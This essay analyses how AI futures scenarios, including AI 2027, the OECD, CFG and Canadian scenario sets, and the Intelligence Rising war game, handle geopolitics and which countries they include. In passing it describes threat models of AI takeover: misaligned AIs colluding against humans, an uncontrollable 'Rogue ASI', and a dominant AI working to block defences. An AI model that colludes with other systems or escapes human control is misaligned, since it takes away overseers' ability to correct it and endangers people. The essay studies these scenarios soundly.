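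Kokotajlo considers the size of the lead crucial. He thinks defenders six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the takeoff. But at least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to set that company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff speeds, replied in the same discussion that a six-month delay seems manageable if a hostile AI needs years to build its factories and robots. Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, warned that having several advanced AIs wouldn't help if all of them were misaligned, because they could join forces against humans and share the proceeds.

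Kokotajlo makes a good case that countries without an advanced AI of their own couldn't hold out for long. His explanation of why no rival survives is weaker, because it depends on a merger of American companies that he says he imagines but the race ending doesn't describe. Shareholders, courts, competition authorities and allied governments might all oppose a merger on that scale. Without a description of the merger, readers can't judge whether those opponents would fail, as the ending requires.

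Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story up to about 2035, showing who builds the defences and when. He predicted that Buterin would struggle because nobody in the scenario could build them before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be working to prevent it. The challenge is a fair test of Buterin's argument, as the missing merger would be of Kokotajlo's. Buterin writes that his argument grows stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive, and Kokotajlo agrees that a later arrival leaves more room for defence.

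### How the predictions have fared

The scenario's record so far offers some evidence on these assumptions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo) compared the scenario's 2025 chapters with what had happened. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. In August the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, raised the 65% estimate to between 70% and 90%.

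The table gives some of the results from February.

| Prediction about 2025 | In the scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
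| Leading company wants to win an arms race against China | Yes | Not graded |

The last two rows contain most of the 2025 chapters' material on competition and geopolitics. Lifland and Kokotajlo quote the sentence about an arms race with China but grade only the speed of AI's help with research. The government appears briefly in these chapters, when OpenBrain assures it that the new model will refuse malicious requests, and China is the only foreign country with any part. The grading therefore shows that the team is good at forecasting technology and revenue, but it gives almost no evidence about their political judgement. Someone good at the first may not be good at the second, because a forecaster can extend a trend in computing power but has no similar trend to follow for what a Chinese leader will decide.

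The scenario's political events begin in 2026, and by the end of that year the signs were mixed. There was little evidence that Beijing was nationalising AI research. Washington and Beijing had started talking earlier than in the scenario. Public hostility to AI had grown, as predicted, but it affected American elections more than it does in the scenario. These three loose comparisons are too few to score the political predictions, and the posts listed by the AI Futures Project in late November 2026 include no separate grading of them.

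One political prediction in *AI 2027* will be easy to check. In *AI 2027 media reactions criticism*, AI Futures Project defended its forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, even though AI would have advanced hacking abilities. It argued that the most frightening capabilities would stay secret and that it takes a lot to shift the results of Gallup's poll. In the story, the figure rises to 20% after the October leak. If it is much higher before any leak, AI Futures Project will have underestimated public concern.

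Of the scenario's predictions, the leading company's lead over its American rivals matters most for how many actors to include. That prediction was wrong, and the error suggests including more. The leading American companies were within two months of each other, and Kokotajlo had said that a gap of less than three months would make him more hopeful. This doesn't refute him, because he was writing about gaps during takeoff, and the scenario's leads widen once AI does the research. But the scenario begins with a clear leader, and none had emerged by early 2026.

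Slower progress also gives other countries more time. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their personal forecasts in February were later still. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later, and Lifland's was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. The faster pace reported in August reduces this extra time somewhat. The MIRI reviewer had predicted that the scenario would look too fast in hindsight, but Lifland and Kokotajlo don't attribute the slower progress to the kind of political shock the reviewer had in mind.

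### When a realistic story gives bad advice

A forecast that is right to leave out an actor can still mislead someone who uses it to choose a policy. In the illustration above, a forecaster who ignores five actors with a combined 23% chance of diverting events will be right 77% of the time. But if the policy is a treaty in which the United States and China stop developing advanced AI, and the five actors are countries that might host a banned project, the treaty has a 23% chance of failing because of them. In a scenario with only two countries, no outside country can undermine the treaty, so it looks much safer than it is.

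The MIRI reviewer raises this problem with the slowdown ending. The reviewer expects that if the United States and China both paused, people who wanted faster progress would take models to other countries and start new projects there. In the story, companies outside the two countries hold about a fifth of the world's AI compute, which such projects could use. The reviewer concludes that only a global moratorium seems likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

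Leaving out what other countries could do can also make a good policy look hopeless. *AI 2027* may do this to a European call for a pause in its account of the October summits.

Buterin disagrees with the scenario, so he gives different advice on what to do now. If the leading AI can easily defeat everyone else, the only sensible policy is to make sure it is benevolent, which gives well-meaning people a reason to help a responsible company win. But if other countries can defend themselves, a single dominant AI is a danger in its own right, because it leaves no one able to stop it if it goes wrong. Buterin therefore thinks that racing to beat China and opposing open-weight models are both riskier than the scenario makes them appear. Kokotajlo agrees that building one dominant AI isn't the only way forward and would prefer international governance.

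Alexander's career advice also depends on which groups a scenario includes. Because he expects a handful of insiders to determine whether AI is safe, he suggests that people who care about safety should join AI companies instead of leaving in protest. He says he hasn't checked this idea with experts. If takeoff were slower and a movement were strong enough to win elections, the same people might achieve more by resigning and campaigning.

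Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a slowdown ending that gave researchers more than two or three months to solve alignment, but gave up because they couldn't make the necessary geopolitics believable. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026), which Lifland co-wrote, recommends a much longer delay rather than predicting one. In it, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

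The recommendation involves more countries than the forecast did. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the agreement would start with the United States and China but eventually include every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, absent from *AI 2027*, would have to take part. The plan still depends heavily on China wanting an agreement. In the online discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan concedes that China would have much less reason to want one if it caught up with the United States, or if its leaders didn't realise that being a few months behind could be fatal.

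## How do planners build geopolitical differences into a set of scenarios?

A single forecast such as *AI 2027* can give only one answer to each political question, such as whether China keeps up or whether a treaty holds, while a set of scenarios can cover several. Planners choose a few *strategic parameters*, features of the world that they vary between scenarios, and write a scenario for each combination they think worth studying. The choice of parameters largely determines which countries matter. If nothing about India varies across the set, India will probably have the same small part in every scenario.

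### Two axes

The simplest method is the two-by-two matrix. The planner picks two uncertainties, allows two values for each, and gets four scenarios. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, discussed such a set in October 2024, at a meeting that Canada and Greece chaired. It also invited non-members, business representatives and trade unions, and paid particular attention to emerging and developing economies (OECD, 2024). Its expert group on AI futures provided a key input. In its first year, the group had ranked more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy needs (OECD, 2025).

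One axis is how much priority global governance gives to safety and responsibility. The other is how much it gives to inclusion and access.

| | Inclusion and access achieved | Inclusion and access neglected |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety and responsibility achieved** | Trustworthy AI that benefits everyone | Trustworthy AI that benefits only some |
| **Safety and responsibility neglected** | Widely available AI that people can't trust | Neither |

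Both axes describe goals. That suits a meeting about what global rules should achieve, but it is less useful to a finance minister who wants to prepare for a Chinese lead. The OECD had participants discuss "evolving global power dynamics" in all four scenarios, but the scenarios' definitions don't differ in who leads.

One square of the matrix can therefore contain very different worlds. Trustworthy AI might benefit only some countries because the United States and China jointly license a few companies and bar everyone else from building advanced systems, or because three rival blocs each reserve their best models for their allies. Kenya lacks access in both cases, but in the second it can negotiate with each bloc for access. A planner who writes only one scenario for that square will miss one of these possibilities.

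### Five scenarios and ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also has two axes, but they describe what might happen rather than what people want. The first is the pace of progress, with AI either speeding up its own development or levelling off into narrower products. The second is concentration, or whether one dominant developer or several competitors build advanced AI. The think tank wrote five scenarios, each with two endings.

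| Scenario and endings | China | Europe | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plateau*: A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem | Stays in a trade war with the United States, with AI as one priority among many | Builds on open models and nearly catches up; in the second ending, creates a cyber police force | Middle Eastern investors help to pay for European projects |
| *Big AI*: The agent economy; Silicon blackmail | Falls more than a year behind for lack of chips | Produces a competitive model in the first ending; in the second, loses American services when it refuses to weaken its laws | None with a part of its own |
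| *Diplomacy*: Licensed utopia; Unstable pause | Agrees with Washington to restrict new releases; signs a wider treaty in the first ending | Pledges 35% of the capacity of its new AI data centres to safety research | Britain and Canada organise a security summit |
| *Arms race*: Hot war; Multipolar world | Merges its AI companies, steals American models and moves against Taiwan | Becomes a third power in the second ending | Britain and India try to mediate; Russia gains ground in Ukraine |
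| *Take-off*: The cognitive revolution; Loss of control | Publishes open-weight models close to the American frontier | Moves closer to Beijing and concentrates on using AI | None with a part of its own |

Europe's role changes the most. In *Big AI*, it depends partly on how widely an American rule applies. In the first ending, Washington stops American companies from publishing their largest models, and a European company fills the gap with a model trained on a new European cluster. In the second, Washington forbids cloud providers from hosting the training of large open-weight models anywhere, and threatens to restrict chip exports to countries that don't comply. Europe responds with fines and surprise audits, and American companies pause their services.

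The EU reaches the fourth step of the representation scale in *Multipolar world*. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan leads to a nuclear standoff with the United States, and the two countries agree to suspend some military AI programmes. Neither trusts the other, so the EU and several neutral countries station inspectors in data centres and chip factories. The EU then argues that it can't monitor what it doesn't understand, and wins consent to develop advanced AI itself, with Americans and Chinese overseeing its supply chain. The EU gains power here by providing inspections that both rivals need, whereas the European leaders in *AI 2027* only demand a pause.

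This ending came out of the study's expert review. The Centre for Future Generations first assumed that an arms race between states would end in acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that states might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so the Centre wrote both endings. It consulted 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, and excluded people who worked for AI companies. Most of the experts commented on a draft in the autumn of 2024, in writing and in online discussions.

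The reviewers came from a fairly small circle. The 13 outside reviewers whose employers the study lists all work for American, British or Canadian organisations. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, also contributed experts, but the list doesn't name them. Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027* were reviewers, and Daan Juijn, who helped to write the study, later co-wrote *Europe 2031*. These links make it unsurprising that *Arms race* resembles *AI 2027*. Both have a Chinese AI zone beside a power station and spies who wait to steal a model until a better one exists. The resemblance isn't independent evidence that these things will happen. No African or Latin American government has its own role in any of the ten endings.

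The two axes also don't explain the set very well. Two values on each axis allow four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must share one. *Diplomacy* and *Arms race* both have fast progress and several competing developers. They differ in whether governments cooperate, which is the most important geopolitical difference in the study but is on neither axis.

### Three questions and eight worlds

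A third question doubles the number of combinations from four to eight. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman combined three questions in a January 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. They asked whether AI will advance to superintelligence or improve more gradually, whether breakthroughs are hard or easy to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier.

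In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted by Kritik Bakis, Sullivan and Feldman argue that people who recommend an AI policy have usually made assumptions about how AI will develop without noticing. Those who want the United States to put frontier research first assume that breakthroughs build on each other and are hard to copy. Those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Sullivan and Feldman want Washington to choose policies that protect the American advantage in several scenarios instead of relying on one scenario.

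Writing out the combinations shows how the answers interact. Suppose superintelligence is coming and is easy to copy. If China is racing, an American lead lasts only until the next theft or publication, so security and an agreement with Beijing matter more than a few extra months of research. If China isn't racing, the United States has more time, but a published model could still end its lead. If superintelligence is hard to copy, the first country to build it may keep its advantage, so a Chinese decision to join the race is far more dangerous.

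China is the only foreign country in the three questions, and the essay starts from a definition of American success. Other governments can still use the eight worlds if they replace that definition with their own. A world of gradual progress and easy copying might disappoint the US government, but it is attractive for India whether or not China races, because Indian companies could choose between cheap suppliers.

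A yes-or-no question about whether China is racing also leaves out a third answer, that its companies are racing but the state is not. Alibaba's aims and the AI Plus plan suggest this answer, and including it would raise the number of worlds from eight to twelve. The addition matters for policy because Washington could still try to keep Beijing from joining the race, an effort that would seem too late if the answer were "yes" and unnecessary if it were "no".

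### How Canada chose five futures out of thirty

In March 2025 about 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss AI and national security. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted the workshop with the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe how they built the futures for it from three parameters:

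- how fast AI improves by 2030, with five values from a complete stall to superintelligence
- whether people can reliably control it, with two values
- how many developers are at the frontier, with three values: many, two or one.

These give 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, of which Cass-Beggs and da Mota selected five:

- *AI Stall*: AI in 2030 is barely better than in 2026, but nearly everyone uses it.
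- *Precarious Precipice*: AI is just short of human level and could jump ahead at any time.
- *Hypercompetition*: two or more actors each control a superintelligence.
- *Hyperpower*: one actor does.
- *Rogue ASI*: nobody can control it.

The planners preferred extreme futures, which are harder to deal with and which governments tend to neglect. They left out a future in which AI stops at human level because developers could run many fast copies of such a system and reach superintelligence almost at once. They included controllable superintelligence, even though they think it highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

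The selection makes sense for officials who want to find gaps in their preparations, but it means that the number of scenarios that share an outcome doesn't indicate how likely that outcome is. Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030, so a policy that works in most of them may work only if superintelligence arrives within a few years.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat geopolitics mostly as background, listing it with pandemics and trade crises among the other variables that readers can change for themselves. But they vary who is in charge within some scenarios. In one version of *Hypercompetition*, five companies control superintelligences: two American, two Chinese and one from another country. In the other, the American and Chinese governments control them, while state projects in Europe and the Middle East are still trying to develop their own. *Hyperpower* has versions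 in which the single superintelligence belongs to the United States, China, another country or an international organisation.

These versions add geography with little work, and they would be very different for Canada. An American monopoly would be in the hands of its neighbour and ally. Workshop participants discussing that version named nuclear war as the first danger, since an adversary might attack before the power gap became too wide. Canada has no part in any of the stories, but it does have one in the recommendations, which urge governments without leading AI companies to prepare agreements that the United States and China could join later.

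### Morphological analysis

With more parameters, planners need a systematic way to sort the combinations. One is *morphological analysis*, in which the planner lists the parameters, lists the possible values of each, combines every value with every other, and removes the inconsistent combinations. Norway has used the method to plan its security policy, and the British government used it for its scenarios of AI in 2030.

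The third step quickly produces an unmanageable number of combinations. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 parameters, which would allow 2^25 combinations, or about 33.6 million, even if each had only two values. It cut the list to nine parameters, but that still left 512 combinations, too many to read one by one.

Planners therefore look for pairs of values that can't occur together. Nine yes-or-no parameters form 36 pairs, each with four possible pairs of values, so there are 144 pairs of values to check. Ruling out one pair of values removes a quarter of the 512 combinations of all nine parameters. For example, the study removed 128 combinations by ruling out an arms race between the American and Chinese governments in any world where AI cannot yet do much of the work of AI research.

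The judgement is also open to dispute. The study strikes out this combination because AI probably wouldn't become a security priority without the rapid gains from automated research. But governments act on what they expect. If American and Chinese leaders both believed that superintelligence was near, they could pour money into a race before AI research was automated, as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma would suggest. The combination is possible, even if unlikely, and planners often most need to see the unlikely combinations. Striking out a combination is safest when its values contradict each other by definition.

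A loosely worded definition can exclude scenarios that planners may not have meant to exclude. The study defines the American lead over China as narrow if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, which, read literally, includes worlds where China is ahead. One of the study's rules removes worlds that combine a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead and no treaty. This makes sense if the front-runner is American, because a company can't be a year ahead of everybody and less than a year ahead of China. But the rule also removes every world without a treaty in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead. Elsewhere the study describes the same parameter as a lead of at least a year, in which case the rule would remove ordinary American dominance. In the finished scenarios China catches up with the United States but never gets clearly ahead, and a reader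 can't tell whether the planners considered a clear Chinese lead and rejected it.

Planners can also lose countries and movements when they shorten their list of parameters. The Centre for Future Generations wanted its nine parameters to be as independent as possible, so it dropped any that mainly cause or result from the others. These included a Chinese move against Taiwan and public backlash, which works by making a treaty or an end to scaling more likely. This rule avoids counting the same thing twice, but it will tend to exclude popular movements because they nearly always act through governments. The study also set a very high threshold for a backlash, requiring more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens to want AI progress shut down completely. In the 2026 American midterms, opponents of data centres changed state policies with much less support than that.

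### A worked example

Suppose a planner in Delhi wants a set of scenarios for the early 2030s in which other countries' politics differ. Four parameters are enough to show the method:

- *Who leads*: the United States, China, or several states with models of about equal quality.
- *Catching up*: fast if a state that falls behind can match the leader within a year, slow if it takes longer.
- *Cooperation*: yes if the United States, China and any other leading states have agreed on limits that they can check, otherwise no.
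- *Anti-AI populists*: yes if a movement hostile to AI governs at least one large democracy, otherwise no.

The answers can be combined in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways. The planner then removes any combinations that contradict themselves. If several states have stayed level for years, a country that slips behind must be able to catch up quickly, or the group would soon break up. The planner therefore rules out any combination with both several leaders and slow catching up. There are four of these, one for each way of answering the last two questions, so 20 remain.

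The planner should not remove many more combinations. Countries might still cooperate when populists are in office. Populists often dislike treaties, but a president who won by attacking AI companies might welcome a treaty that limits them. China could also lead while populists govern a democracy, for example if an American government has stopped the construction of data centres.

Nobody can plan for 20 futures, so planners next choose a handful that differ as much as possible. One useful rule is to include every permitted pair of values in at least one scenario. In this example, that takes at least six scenarios. Two have the United States in the lead, one with slow catching up and one with fast, and two have China in the lead with the same difference. The other two have several leaders, one with cooperation and one without. The six in the table below also cover all the other permitted pairs.

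Planners then have to turn each row into a story that explains how its values came about. In "Chinese rules", American voters elect a president who halts most new data centres. Chinese companies pull more than a year ahead, and Beijing accepts limits on the most dangerous systems in return for an end to American chip controls. In "Free-for-all", American, Chinese, French and Emirati developers are about level, and a new German government bans large data centres. The other countries ignore Germany's call for limits and compete for the engineers who leave Germany.

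### Testing a policy

The planner can now ask how one policy would turn out in each world. Suppose India is considering an exclusive deal to give American companies land and electricity for data centres. In return, Indian users would have guaranteed access to the companies' best models. India would promise not to let Chinese or other foreign developers use those sites. The results below are judgements made for this example, and another planner might disagree with some of them.

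| Scenario | Who leads | Catching up | Cooperation | Anti-AI populists in office | How the deal turns out for India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American dominance | United States | Slow | No | No | Well, since nobody else has comparable models, though Washington could cut off access |
| Limits from Washington | United States | Fast | Yes | Yes | Well, if companies that can't build in America may still build abroad |
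| Chinese rules | China | Slow | Yes | Yes | Badly, because India is tied to models more than a year behind the best |
| Narrow Chinese lead | China | Fast | No | No | Indifferently, since American models are only months behind |
| Shared frontier | Several states | Fast | Yes | No | Indifferently; access is easy to get, but hosting data centres gives India a say in inspections |
| Free-for-all | Several states | Fast | No | Yes | Badly, because India has given up the chance to play suppliers off against each other |

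Looking at why the deal fails is more useful than counting good and bad results, because the six worlds aren't equally likely. In both bad cases it fails because of the exclusive clause, so the planner can test the policy again without it. India would offer the same land and electricity but keep the right to host other developers. The deal would then work in "Free-for-all" and do less damage in "Chinese rules".

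The change is risky in the "American dominance" scenario, where American companies have no serious competitors and might refuse a deal that isn't exclusive. To decide whether to take that risk, planners need to estimate how likely the scenario is. Even without an estimate, the exercise shows that the disagreement is about how long the American lead will last. An Indian minister who insists on the exclusive deal is assuming a long lead and can be asked to defend that assumption.

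Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort policies in a similar way. "No regrets" policies help in most or all of their scenarios, and include better defences against cyberattacks, protection for whistleblowers and shared emergency plans for AI incidents. "Necessary bets" are policies a government would need in one particular scenario, such as an agreement that could stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. In the Indian example, the exclusive clause is a bet, while more electricity would be a no-regrets policy because India would benefit from it in all six worlds.

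The usual advice is to carry out the no-regrets policies now and only prepare the bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think the stakes may be too high for that and suggest starting on both as soon as possible. This is reasonable for a treaty, which takes years to negotiate, but some of their bets conflict. For *AI Stall* they recommend removing regulations that hold back the use of AI, while for *Precarious Precipice* they recommend international limits on how much of society AI automates, if these prove necessary. A government can prepare for both but can't fully carry out both at once, so it eventually has to decide which scenario it thinks it is in.

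### Adding regions, or setting them by rule

The worked example still treats most of the world as background. A "yes" for populists could mean a populist American president or a populist German chancellor, although only the president can directly restrict the leading American companies. Africa does not appear in any of the four parameters.

Adding a parameter for each missing region soon produces an unmanageable number of combinations. If the planner added Africa's choice between American technology, Chinese technology and a mixture, the original 24 combinations would become 72. With three values each for Africa, the EU, Japan and the Gulf monarchies, there would be 1,944. A planner can avoid this by keeping the six worlds and retelling each from the perspective of several capitals, preferably with help from people who live there. Planners can also run a simulation game with players for the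 missing countries.

A planner can also decide part of the geopolitics in advance and apply it to every scenario. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, did this in a worldbuilding contest in 2022. Entrants had to describe a hopeful world in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AGI. Under the ground rules, the United States, the EU and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, India, Africa and South America were quickly rising as major players, and there had been no major war or other global catastrophe.

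Such a rule adds no combinations, and it changes the question writers have to answer. An entrant couldn't leave Africa out just because it trains no frontier models. They had to work out how it might become powerful anyway, perhaps because cheap solar power attracted data centres or a common market gave African governments more weight in negotiations. It would also be useful to learn that nobody could think of a believable route.

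The contest's entries are not evidence that Africa will rise, because they all assumed it. The rules also excluded war, though a war over Taiwan is one of the most likely ways for the balance of power to change. They named one country and two whole continents as rising powers, as if Nigeria and Rwanda, or Brazil and Argentina, would rise together and want the same things. An entrant could satisfy the rule on Africa with one sentence about a booming Lagos and set the rest of the story in California. A stricter rule would require an African government to make at least one decision that changes how the story ends.

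## What do simulation games show about how countries might act?

*AI 2027* scripts both what the American President does and how China responds. In a simulation game such as Intelligence Rising, different people make those decisions, and neither side knows what the other has planned. The players regularly race, spy on each other and break treaties. But most have been young, well-off and educated people from Europe and North America, so the game is better evidence of how such people imagine the Chinese government than of what it would do.

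### Why play a scenario instead of writing it?

Part of the case for games comes from research on forecasting. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) cite work in which experts and novices tried to predict decisions in conflicts by imagining themselves in the other side's position. Both groups did badly. When people took the roles of the parties and dealt with each other, their decisions came much closer to the real ones, probably because one person, even an expert, can't keep track of several parties who want different things and keep reacting to one another.

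That is a warning to anyone who writes a scenario alone or with a few like-minded colleagues. However, the researchers could check the players' decisions against how those conflicts had ended, which nobody can do yet for a game about superintelligence.

Roles also change how people read evidence. In another study that Avin and colleagues cite, people who saw the same data made different forecasts depending on their role. Someone playing China may therefore find a six-month American lead more alarming than an analyst in California would. *Rehearsing the future*, an online essay about tabletop exercises, adds that players practise making decisions under time pressure, which they can't learn from a written strategy.

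### A session of Intelligence Rising

Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) conceived the game after joining a three-person role play in Oxford in 2017, which "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. The game now usually has 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing the governments of the United States and China and two playing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the companies can also be OpenAI or DeepSeek, and that a game takes four to five hours.

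Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe the rules. Each turn covers two years and goes roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate with each other.
2. Each team picks two policy actions. These can be anything its players think of, from extra visas for AI researchers to a naval blockade.
3. Each team divides its research capacity between AI projects. It can keep these choices secret, and its policy actions too.
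4. Once every team has committed itself, the facilitator works out all the results together and describes how the world has changed.

Research follows a "technology tree", a chart of which advances make others possible. One branch covers AI that understands language and the world, and the other AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. As teams advance, they can develop products, weapons and safety techniques. Some products cause problems such as disinformation, which reduce global stability unless players deal with them. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and can fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

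The facilitator keeps scores for each team's soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. If the Chinese government secretly tries to steal research from Alphabet, the facilitator compares the two teams' cyber power and rolls dice, so even a strong defence can fail. Dice also decide an American election every second turn, with adjustments for things like unemployment and foreign interference.

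CSER says that games often span 10 to 14 years, or five to seven turns. A government gets two policy actions per turn, so it can take only 10 to 14 in a game of that length. The designers wanted attention to be scarce. An American team that spends one action on winning an election and another on Taiwan can't act on AI safety until the next turn, two years later.

The game typically ends when a team is ready to deploy "radically transformative AI", meaning either AGI or a collection of AI services of similar power. The facilitator asks whether the team would rather wait. If it goes ahead, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds. Often several teams reach this point in the same turn. Each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe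 would be 49% with two systems and 34% with three.

### What happened in 43 games

Three of the game's creators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. They described what they learned in a 2024 paper and then in the journal *Futures* in February 2025. Both publications cover the same games, so they count as one body of evidence.

Technology companies almost always raced each other when their research was public. They told both governments that safety was important, then cut corners on it as the game neared its end. No team delayed deployment because of an imminent danger, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

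In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the side in the lead to stop it from deploying its AI system. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events, and it often surprised the victims near the end of the game. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to get its chip factories. The invasion set American companies back but usually didn't decide the outcome.

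The best endings nearly always depended on early cooperation that included ways to check compliance. Teams that left negotiations until the last turns usually failed to reach a satisfactory deal. Even when players agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, at least one team with a large research capacity usually broke the agreement. Some players paused before they reached AGI so that they could verify its safety. This often prevented a catastrophe, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues say such a pause may be less realistic.

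Players in the role of companies were the least responsible. Surprisingly, those who played the Chinese government tended to put the development of aligned AI first, and took safety at least as seriously as those who played the American government. As a result, when China won the race, players had often done as much as possible to make AI safe. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings.

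### Results that come from the rules

Some of these patterns depend heavily on how the game works. For example, Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the game so that companies would get ahead unless governments acted early. The table lists several reported patterns alongside the rules that make them more likely.

| What tends to happen | Rule that encourages it |
|---|---|
| Governments react too late to new AI products | Companies' products keep creating problems, and a government has two policy actions in two years |
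| China nationalises its companies more easily than the United States does | The American team has to pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or the courts |
| China's policy is steadier than America's | The American team faces an election every second turn |
| Somebody breaks the treaty | The facilitator may ask each team in secret whether it wants to comply or defect |
| AI arrives within a few turns | The designers set the pace of progress faster than they themselves expected |

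These rules reflect real features of the United States, which has elections and courts that could obstruct a takeover of Microsoft. But if a designer assumes that China is stable, nobody learns anything new about China when the game shows it as stable. A rule that made the Chinese team roll for a leadership struggle every few years might produce a very different pattern.

The rapid progress also had the practical purpose of keeping the political situation familiar, because players in a game that ran to 2100 would have had to imagine governments that don't exist yet. Rapid progress favours the actors who are already ahead, for the same reason a fast takeoff does in a written scenario.

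Players may not notice how much the rules affect the outcome. CSER says one purpose of the game is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, and the facilitators say that some players' beliefs changed a great deal. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted the Trump administration to play, to help it realise that some coordination was necessary. He may well be right about coordination, but if a disastrous ending convinced an official, that ending would have depended partly on dice rolls.

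### Who was playing China?

Intelligence analysts use the term *mirror-imaging* for the mistake of assuming that a foreign government reasons the way they do. A game lets someone other than the author speak for China, but that person can still make this mistake if they come from the author's social circle.

Of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, 21 were for groups in Britain, 7 for groups in the United States, 6 for groups in Belgium, Sweden or France, and 1 for a student group in Singapore. The other eight were fully remote. Five of the 43 took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

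Such players know the technology well, but they are unusually worried about it. When they play the Chinese government and put aligned AI first, they may be attributing their own priorities to Beijing. Published Chinese policy emphasises spreading AI through the economy, but it doesn't show whether this portrayal is accurate.

If players were projecting their own concerns, we might expect them to give those concerns to Alphabet too, but the same kind of people played companies as reckless. One possible explanation is that players had a ready-made picture of a profit-seeking technology company, and the game rewards companies for getting ahead. They may have had a much vaguer idea of how a Chinese minister thinks, so they did what they would do in the minister's place. This is a guess, but it fits the facilitators' remark that players were much more comfortable in Western roles.

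Players may also portray a country inaccurately even when they are comfortable playing it. The facilitators found that even Americans had trouble switching from a Democratic president to a Republican one. This matters because, in the games, elections that replaced a Democrat with a Republican usually disrupted international agreements and tended to end badly. Gruetzemacher told Axios that changes of power in the United States are among the biggest influences on the race. Players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways, which the facilitators take as a sign that the real future is uncertain. The variation could also arise because players drawn from the AI safety world don't know many Republicans.

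Players also simplified China's internal politics. The Chinese government and company teams often acted as one and spent most of their turns at the same table, although nobody had told them to. A real company might want something different from the state, as Alibaba's aims suggest. Because the Chinese teams act together, China rarely gets beyond the fourth step of the scale in these games, while the American government and American companies routinely deceive each other.

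The games also affected their facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. Over the years they grew more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. That view may be sensible, but it rests partly on how mostly Western players imagined a careful Chinese government. Organisers could test how much the players' backgrounds matter by having groups in Shanghai and London each play both governments under the same rules.

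### How good are the facilitators' memories?

The facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after every game, but only 17 of the 43 games have one. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client. Before the study, each of the three facilitators received a document based on the forms for his own games. Each wrote answers to three questions separately, and then they sorted the answers into groups together. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who hadn't facilitated any of the games, led the process.

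That is more careful than asking three people what they remember, but it isn't an independent check, because the facilitators wrote the forms and had been exchanging lessons for years. Some of the games were also nearly four years old by then. The results are mostly phrases like "often" or "in quite a few games" rather than counts, and people remember a nuclear war more easily than inconclusive talks. Attacks by the losing side may therefore have been rarer than the facilitators think.

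The finding that no team delayed deployment is more reliable, because three people who worry about AI safety would probably have remembered even one exception.

### Countries without a team

Some early, unstructured games had players representing Europe, the United Nations, armed forces and campaign groups. In one game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. When the game's story ended in 2035, unemployment was 17.1%, a basic income kept most people content, the press was reporting that somebody had built AGI, and China was preparing to found a small city on Mars.

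Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that teams that could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern its development had few options and rarely changed the outcome much. This is the most direct support that games offer for limiting scenarios to a few actors. But in the unstructured games, whether an action succeeded depended on what the facilitator thought was realistic. If an EU player had threatened to stop ASML from servicing American chip factories, the threat would have worked only if the facilitator knew about ASML and believed that the US government would care. The result therefore partly reflects the facilitator's own expert opinion about Europe's leverage.

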